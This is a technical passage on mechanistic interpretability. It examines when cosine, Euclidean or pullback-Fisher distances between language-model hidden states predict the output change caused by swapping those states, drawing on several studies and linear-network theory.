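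Picozzi used a related distance to compare ten models, including some that are not transformers. The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions P and Q is

d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σ √(P(i)Q(i))

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and π, about 3.14, for distributions with no tokens in common. For each model, Picozzi measured the distances between its predictions for 200 pieces of text, then compared the rankings of these distances across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between states in the middle layers.

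In this comparison, different models are more alike in which texts lead to similar predictions than in which texts have nearby states. This is unsurprising because training optimizes the models' predictions and allows them to store information in different ways. The result does not test the pullback metric in the middle layers, because Picozzi calculated the Fisher–Rao distances directly from the predictions.

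### Predicting the effect of a reworded prompt

Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested the metric on complete changes of wording. They wrote messages from imaginary bank customers and selected 200. They made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. They gave these prompts to Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Small and measured how much the distribution over the first token of the reply changed, using the average of the KL divergences in both directions.

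The researchers measured distances between the input embeddings of whole messages, before any layer had processed them. They used the metric to compute distance in three ways. They measured the length of the step between the prompts with the metric at one prompt, averaged the lengths given by the metrics at both prompts, or added up short lengths along the straight line between the prompts, using six points including the two ends.

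The choice matters for the earlier step from (3, 0) to (−3, 0). The metric gives a length of 0.60 at either end, so averaging the two also gives 0.60. Adding up the length along the whole path gives 2.94, close to the maximum Fisher–Rao distance of 3.14, because the path crosses the steep region in the middle.

The table gives the average rank correlation between each distance and the actual change in output. Cavanagh and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each message and its variants. "All pairs" includes comparisons between two variants, while "original to variant" includes only the 50 changes from the original message.

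| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B, all pairs | Qwen3-0.6B, original to variant | GPT-2 Small, all pairs | GPT-2 Small, original to variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, first prompt only | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, average of both ends | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Fisher, along the path | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The rise from 0.21 to 0.84 is the paper's main result, but the two distances don't use the same information. The path version evaluates the model at the reworded prompt and at several points between the original prompt and the reworded one. Running only the reworded prompt would measure the change exactly and take less compute, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge.

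A high correlation also follows partly from how the path version is defined. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains that the Fisher–Rao distance between two predictions can never exceed the length of a path between the corresponding states. With enough points, the path version measures the length of the route the prediction takes from one distribution to the other. The correlation of 0.84 shows that this route is usually direct enough for its length to reflect the distance between its ends.

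Moving in a straight line between two states sometimes takes the model's output on a detour. Park and colleagues followed the line between the final states of two contexts, one that led to "Paris" and one that led to "Berlin". Near the middle, the model favoured tokens that suited both contexts, such as "the" and "called". In the prompt study, the points between two embeddings do not correspond to any token, and GPT-2 was about four times as sensitive near the middle of the path as at the ends.

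The version that uses only the original prompt comes closest to a real prediction, because it does not require running the variant. On Qwen, its correlation was 0.22, about the same as for Euclidean distance. Its score of 0.40 over all pairs is less relevant, since the "first prompt" is itself a variant in 1,225 of the 1,275 pairs for each message. On GPT-2, the original prompt provided useful information. Of the five variants that the metric ranked as most disruptive, an average of 1.39 were among the actual top five, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

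The metric at the original prompt underestimated the effect of replacing function words such as prepositions and pronouns. For example, Qwen's system prompt told it to use the customer's language, and it answered "someone stole my card can you shut it down" in English. Replacing "you" with "Vous" made it reply in French. This replacement was the most disruptive of the 50 changes, but the metric at the original prompt ranked it 26th. Euclidean distance ranked it 32nd, and the path version ranked it second.

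This test was also unusually hard for Euclidean distance because the researchers had chosen each replacement from the 40 tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the prompts for one message were nearly the same distance apart. For Qwen, the standard deviation of these distances was only 15 per cent of their average. A measure that varies so little can't rank effects well, which helps to explain why Euclidean distance scored 0.21 here while activation strength scored 0.896 in Picozzi's experiment.

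### Steps that are too long for the metric

The metric describes the model's sensitivity at one state, so it is less reliable for larger steps away from that state. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) added random noise to states at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. If the metric's approximation held at every distance, the KL divergence would grow with the square of the noise level. The table compares the measured KL divergences with values extrapolated on that assumption from the measurement at noise level 0.5.

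| Noise level | Forecast KL | Measured median KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | (starting point) | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 3.8 |

The forecast is accurate for small noise, somewhat too low for moderate noise and far too high for the largest noise. If the noise level is the standard deviation of each of the 768 entries, a level of 1 moves the state by about 28 units. Giglemiani and colleagues found that early states of GPT-2 from different texts were about 40 units apart. An ordinary swap between unrelated texts can therefore easily move the state too far for the approximation to be accurate.

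Averaging over many directions of random noise also hides how large the metric's error can be in a single case. On a plateau, the metric is small and predicts that a swap will have little effect, even if the other state lies beyond a steep boundary. Near a boundary, it can overestimate the effect of a swap because the change in output soon levels off.

A longer step can change the output even where the metric is exactly zero. Suppose the logit for "of" is h₁h₂, again with a logit of 0 for "account". At (0, 0), a small change in either coordinate has no first-order effect on the logit, so G is zero in every direction. But moving to (2, 2) raises the logit to 4 and the probability of "of" from 0.50 to 0.98.

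The metric may still help to choose between directions when it estimates the KL divergence poorly. Wang and colleagues tested this in small artificial models where they could calculate the least disruptive direction exactly. Typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance within which their theory guarantees an accurate estimate, but the direction chosen with the metric had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the least disruptive one.

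In trained models, this benefit shrank as steps grew. Picozzi predicted how much less KL divergence would result from steps chosen with the metric than from Euclidean steps with the same intended effect. The measured advantage was 92 per cent of the prediction for the smallest of three step sizes and 76 per cent for the largest.

### The choice of output and the cost

A metric also applies only to the output it is derived from. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) defines G for the logits at one chosen position in the text. A step can have zero length under the metric for the next token and still change a prediction ten tokens later. In the prompt study, the metric covers only the first token of the reply, so two prompts could be close under it and still lead to different answers after the same opening word.

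The Jacobian also depends on the states at other positions in the prompt, so the same vector at "bank" can have a different metric after "steep" than after "local". To replace a swap test over a set of contexts, a researcher would need to compute the metric in each context.

The full metric requires a lot of computation because J has as many columns as the state has entries. For their 8-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of G on selected vectors without computing J. This took 280 forward passes and 140 backward passes through the later layers for each starting state. They also restricted the calculation to the 1,000 most likely tokens.

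A single swap needs only one forward pass through those layers and gives the exact change in the output, however far apart the states are. The metric takes less compute than swapping when a researcher compares thousands of small changes to the same state, because one matrix calculation can score them all.

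## When geometric distance predicts the effect of a swap

Cosine and Euclidean distance sometimes predict the effect of a swap, even though neither accounts for later layers. The pullback Fisher metric G helps show when they do. In the approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, the effect of a short step δ depends on its length and on the weight G gives to its direction. Plain distance captures the length, so it predicts the effect when the weights don't vary much across directions.

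### When the farther pair must have the larger effect

Suppose we compare several pairs of states. Let d be the Euclidean distance between the two states in a pair. Let a and b be the smallest and largest values of δᵀGδ for steps of length 1 in the directions in which the pairs differ. For short steps, the effect of a swap then lies in the range

½ad² ≤ KL ≤ ½bd²

If a is 1 and b is 4, swapping two states 0.1 apart causes a divergence of 0.005 to 0.02 nats, and swapping two states 0.3 apart causes 0.045 to 0.18, so swapping the farther pair must have the larger effect. For two states 0.15 apart, the range is 0.011 to 0.045, which overlaps with the range for 0.1, so either swap could have the larger effect. In general, distance guarantees the order only if one pair is more than √(b/a) times as far apart as the other.

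If some states differ in a direction that has no effect on later layers, a is zero and no distance is large enough to guarantee that a swap has an effect. If all the states lie on one straight line, a equals b and distance perfectly ranks short swaps by the size of their effect. Both conclusions assume that G is roughly the same at every state and in every context, and that no steep boundary lies between the states.

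Distance can predict the average effect under much weaker conditions. If a step of length d has a random direction, its expected effect is ½d² times the average weight over all directions. The effects of individual steps may also be close to that average. For example, if later layers responded equally to 20 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and not at all to the rest, the effects of random steps of the same length would have a standard deviation of only about 31 per cent of their mean. Plain distance therefore looks most accurate in tests with random noise. Differences between real states are not random, so they can lie mostly along directions with unusually high or low weights.

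### Turning a state away from its original direction

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a test with random directions. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark. The model answered 84.6 per cent correctly when prompted to reason step by step and 8.7 per cent when prompted for the final number only. They replaced the state at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the state at one token of the written reasoning, taken from the same layer. They then let the model continue writing and checked whether its final number was right.

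For 100 questions, they collected about 65,000 patches that had led to the right answer. They then repeated these patches with the inserted state h turned away from its original direction:

new state = ‖h‖ (αĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is the unit vector in the direction of h, and û is a random unit vector at right angles to it. The new state has the same length as h, and its cosine with h is α. The table also gives the distance between the two states, which is ‖h‖√(2 − 2α).

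| Cosine with the original state | Distance, relative to the state's length | Patches still giving the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 1.41 | 20.7% |

The success rate fell with each reduction in cosine. It was 100 per cent at a cosine of 1 by construction, because the control included only patches that had already worked. At the lowest cosine, a random vector of the right length succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time. Patches kept about 58 per cent of their advantage over that baseline at a cosine of 0.50 but only 16 per cent at 0.25. Between those two values, success fell most steeply per unit of distance.

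The control suggests only that a state becomes less likely, on average, to have the same effect as it moves away from its original value in random directions. It doesn't show that two real states with a cosine of 0.75 are interchangeable 82.5 per cent of the time. The averages also give more weight to questions on which many patches worked, which may make the rates look more robust than they would be for a typical question.

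The outcome measure was also lenient. Mehrafarin and colleagues counted any continuation that ended in the right number as a success, so a rotated state could pass even if it changed the model's next word or its whole line of reasoning. A test of interchangeability would have to compare the output distributions.

### Distances along a curve of answers

Real states may still differ mainly along one meaningful variable, such as the day of the week. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied four such variables in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts asked, for example, which day comes four days after Monday, or how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. They fitted one curve to the model's states and another to its predictions:

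1. Record the state at the last token of each prompt at layer 28 of 32, and keep the 64 directions in which the states vary most.
2. Average the states of all prompts with the same right answer. "Four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday" both count towards Friday.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the averages, closed into a loop for weekdays and months.
4. For the predictions, keep the probability of each possible answer and put all other tokens into a single "other" class. Average by answer, take square roots, and draw a second curve.

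The square roots turn Euclidean distance into a multiple of the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

Wurgaft and colleagues then measured how far apart the answers were along the curve of predictions. They correlated these distances with distances between states, measured either along the curve of states or in a straight line.

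| Task | Possible answers | Correlation, along the curve of states | Correlation, straight line between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they seem. For letters and ages, the researchers used the true order of the answers to draw both curves. If neighbouring answers are roughly equally spaced, the distance along a curve between two answers is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. Distances along two curves drawn in the same order through unrelated random points in a high-dimensional space would also have a correlation close to 1. The results for weekdays and months are more informative, because the order of the states came from their own positions around a loop.

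The effect of a swap depends on the difference between two predictions, not on the length of a curve between them, so none of the correlations measures it directly. Suppose the model always gives the right weekday a probability of 0.90 and each of its neighbours 0.05. The Hellinger distance from Monday's prediction is then 0.76 for Tuesday's, 0.97 for Wednesday's and 1.00 for Thursday's. Thursday is about three times as far from Monday along the curve as Tuesday is, but swapping in Thursday's state changes the output by only about a third more than swapping in Tuesday's.

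If the seven states were also evenly spaced on a circle, their straight-line distances would correlate with these changes in output at 0.97, compared with 0.91 for distances along the circle. So the low straight-line correlations in the table are not good evidence that straight-line distance fails to predict the effects of swaps.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Straight-line distances between its states had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances along the curve of predictions, partly because the states for the wall at one end and the goal at the other were close together. But they calculated each state's "prediction" from its distances to the average state for each position, so two states that lie very close together must have nearly the same prediction, regardless of that correlation.

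### Steering between two answers

Wurgaft and colleagues also intervened on the model. For pairs of answers such as Tuesday and Friday, they inserted 50 states one at a time, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. Probability moved through the days in between when the states followed the curve, but tended to jump between days that were not neighbours when they followed the straight line. At each point they measured how far the model's prediction p was from q, the closest distribution on the curve of predictions, using −ln Σ√(p(i)q(i)), and they summed the 50 values.

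They then worked in reverse, choosing a route along the curve of predictions and searching for a path of states that would make the model produce it. The search started from a straight line. For weekdays, any bend in the path came from matching the predictions. For the other three tasks, the search also lightly penalised states whose length strayed from a steady change between the two ends, which can bend the path by itself. The R² columns show how closely the resulting path and the straight line followed the curve of states.

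| Task | Departure, steering along the curve | Departure, steering in a straight line | R² of the path found | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Both experiments favour the curve, but neither comparison is entirely even. Steering along the curve changed at most 64 components of the state and kept the rest from the recipient prompt, while straight-line steering replaced the whole state. In the reverse experiment, R² covered only the directions in which the curve of states extends, so the path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score. The two steering routes begin and end at the same pair of averages, apart from the components that steering along the curve left unchanged, so they differ mainly in the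 states between the ends, which an ordinary swap does not pass through.

The method is also biased towards agreement, because averaging by answer removes differences between prompts that share an answer, including differences that might matter to later layers. Wurgaft and colleagues tested additions of up to 20 days in the larger Llama 3.1 70B and found differences that a single average per weekday would have hidden. When they averaged small and large additions separately, the states formed a series of circles instead of one, and the predictions were less certain for larger additions.

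Restricting the predictions to the possible answers has a similar effect. A swap that moved probability from one unrelated word to another would count as no change, because both belong to the "other" class. In these tasks, the variable is also the answer, so its structure appears directly in the output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts such as refusal may not work this way.

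### Swaps between rare and common words

The copying study by Makou and colleagues reports both high geometric similarity and successful swaps between prompts made of rare and common words, which might seem to be broader evidence. IIA for swaps across frequency bands was at least 0.94 in the four larger models. In all five models, the average cross-band IIA at the best layer was within 0.004 of the IIA for swaps within a band.

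The geometric measures, however, compare each full model with a version restricted to the circuit that the researchers had extracted. One of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly two sets of vectors for the same inputs are arranged, ignoring rotation and uniform scaling. Its median was at least 0.93, and at least 0.98 in models with up to 1 billion parameters. But none of these measures shows whether states from rare-word prompts lie close to states from common-word prompts, so the study can't show whether distance predicted the success of a swap.

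The swaps show that the states share a format, but not that their content is equal. At layers 0 to 2, even swaps within a band failed, however similar the states may have been.

Makou and colleagues read predictions from each layer and found that those for rare words settled at 78 to 90 per cent of the model's depth, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. In a middle layer, a rare-word state and a common-word state may therefore be at different stages of the same computation. The researchers tested swaps between frequency bands only at the layer where swaps worked best.

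They also used a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many coordinates to swap, and found the information that distinguishes the bands in 12 to 32 dimensions, or 0.6 to 6.3 per cent of the state. These few dimensions could still account for most of the distance between two states if their values varied enough.

They correlated 64 pairs of measures, each with one measure of representations and one of performance. In 40 of these pairs, the relationship seen across all five models reversed or disappeared within individual models. Models of different sizes differ in many ways at once, so a correlation pooled across models can reflect size alone. Whether distance predicts the effect of a swap should therefore be tested within one model, and preferably within one layer.

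### Why weight noise links geometry and function

Theory can explain why training might make geometry and function agree, although the main results compare whole networks rather than two tokens within one network. Braun and colleagues proved that in linear networks with two layers of weights, neither function nor geometry determines the other. A small example shows this with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each input x has hidden vector W₁x and output W₂W₁x.

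| | Original network | Same function, different geometry | Same geometry, different function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 0.1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Rows of W₂ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, −10), (0, 10) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Hidden vectors | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 0.1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Outputs | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

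Swapping the hidden vectors exchanges the two outputs in both the original network and the network with the same function. But the vectors are 1.41 apart in the original and only 0.1 apart in the other network. Someone who knew only the function could not tell whether a small distance meant a small effect.

The network with the small distance is fragile, because its second matrix has to magnify a tiny difference. Suppose we add independent noise with variance σ² to every weight. Noise in W₂ does more damage when the hidden vectors are long, and noise in W₁ does more damage when the entries of W₂ are large. The expected rise in total squared error over the two inputs is

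2σ² (‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²) + 8σ⁴

where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the hidden vectors and ‖W₂‖² is the same sum for W₂. The bracket equals 4 for the original network and about 203 for the fragile one. Small noise therefore does about 50 times as much damage to the fragile network, even though the two networks behave identically without noise.

Braun and colleagues prove the general result that, among networks that fit the training data equally well, those most robust to weight noise have the smallest ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², once the noise levels are suitably scaled. Minimizing this sum determines how the layers divide the scaling of a signal. If the task requires a signal to be multiplied by s in total, and the first layer multiplies it by u and the second by v, then uv = s, and u² + v² is smallest when both equal √s. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors then remain free, and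 these leave every distance and cosine unchanged.

The matrix of dot products between hidden vectors is then the square root of the matrix of dot products between the outputs on the training inputs. Noise in the inputs does not impose this relationship, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for all networks that compute the same function.

The result implies that two training inputs with the same output have the same hidden vector in these robust networks, so distant hidden vectors can't be interchangeable. Swaps across equal distances can still have unequal effects. If the task multiplies one signal by 4 and another by 1, the second layer multiplies them by 2 and 1, so a hidden difference along the stronger signal changes the output twice as much as an equal difference along the weaker one. In that case, swapping the more distant of two pairs is certain to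 have the larger effect only if that pair is more than twice as far apart as the other.

Without such a constraint, methods for comparing networks can give misleading results. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, linear regression could often predict one network's hidden vectors from another's even when the networks computed different functions. Whether this worked depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

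### Networks with non-linear units

The same freedom exists in non-linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden vectors for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class on the training set. They also added useless units, duplicated units or rescaled them, which left the network's function exactly the same but made the networks degrade faster under weight noise. Duplication did less harm than the other two changes because noise in the copies partly averaged out.

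Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the theory to non-linear networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of changes that preserve the network's function alters the hidden vectors only through three basic operations and their reverses. The operations are adding a hidden unit whose effect on the output is zero or cancels out, duplicating a unit and splitting its contribution to the output between the copies, and rescaling a unit while compensating in the next layer. With ReLU, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes that unit contribute much more to distances between hidden vectors.

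Networks that learned XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, illustrate the result. Networks with exactly the same function could have almost unrelated patterns of similarity between their hidden vectors, and networks with different functions could have very similar patterns.

Extra width increases this freedom. Theiss and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities in a network with a fixed reference pattern, such as one measured in a brain. For ReLU networks, adding units widens the range of possible correlations with the reference, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If no test input is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For ten such inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

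A preference for small weights can remove this freedom. Let u be the length of a ReLU unit's incoming weights, including its bias, and v the length of its outgoing weights. The unit's contribution to the output depends on uv. As in the linear case, u² + v² is smallest for a given product when u and v are equal, so a unit that contributes more to the output also has more effect on the hidden geometry. The weights of units that contribute nothing go to zero. Theiss and colleagues prove that this preference gives a unique pattern of similarities, provided the function needs no auxiliary units and the contributions of its features are linearly independent. All six of their basic XOR solutions meet these conditions. The proof covers networks selected for small weights, not directly for robustness to noise.

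Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks in this direction but doesn't guarantee that they reach the minimum. Transformers also differ from the networks in these proofs because they have many layers, later attention can draw on other positions, and the residual stream carries a state past each block. In a trained model the later layers are fixed, so for two tokens, agreement between distance and swap effect depends on whether their states differ in directions that those layers weight about equally. Researchers have to measure this at the layer and in the contexts they care about.
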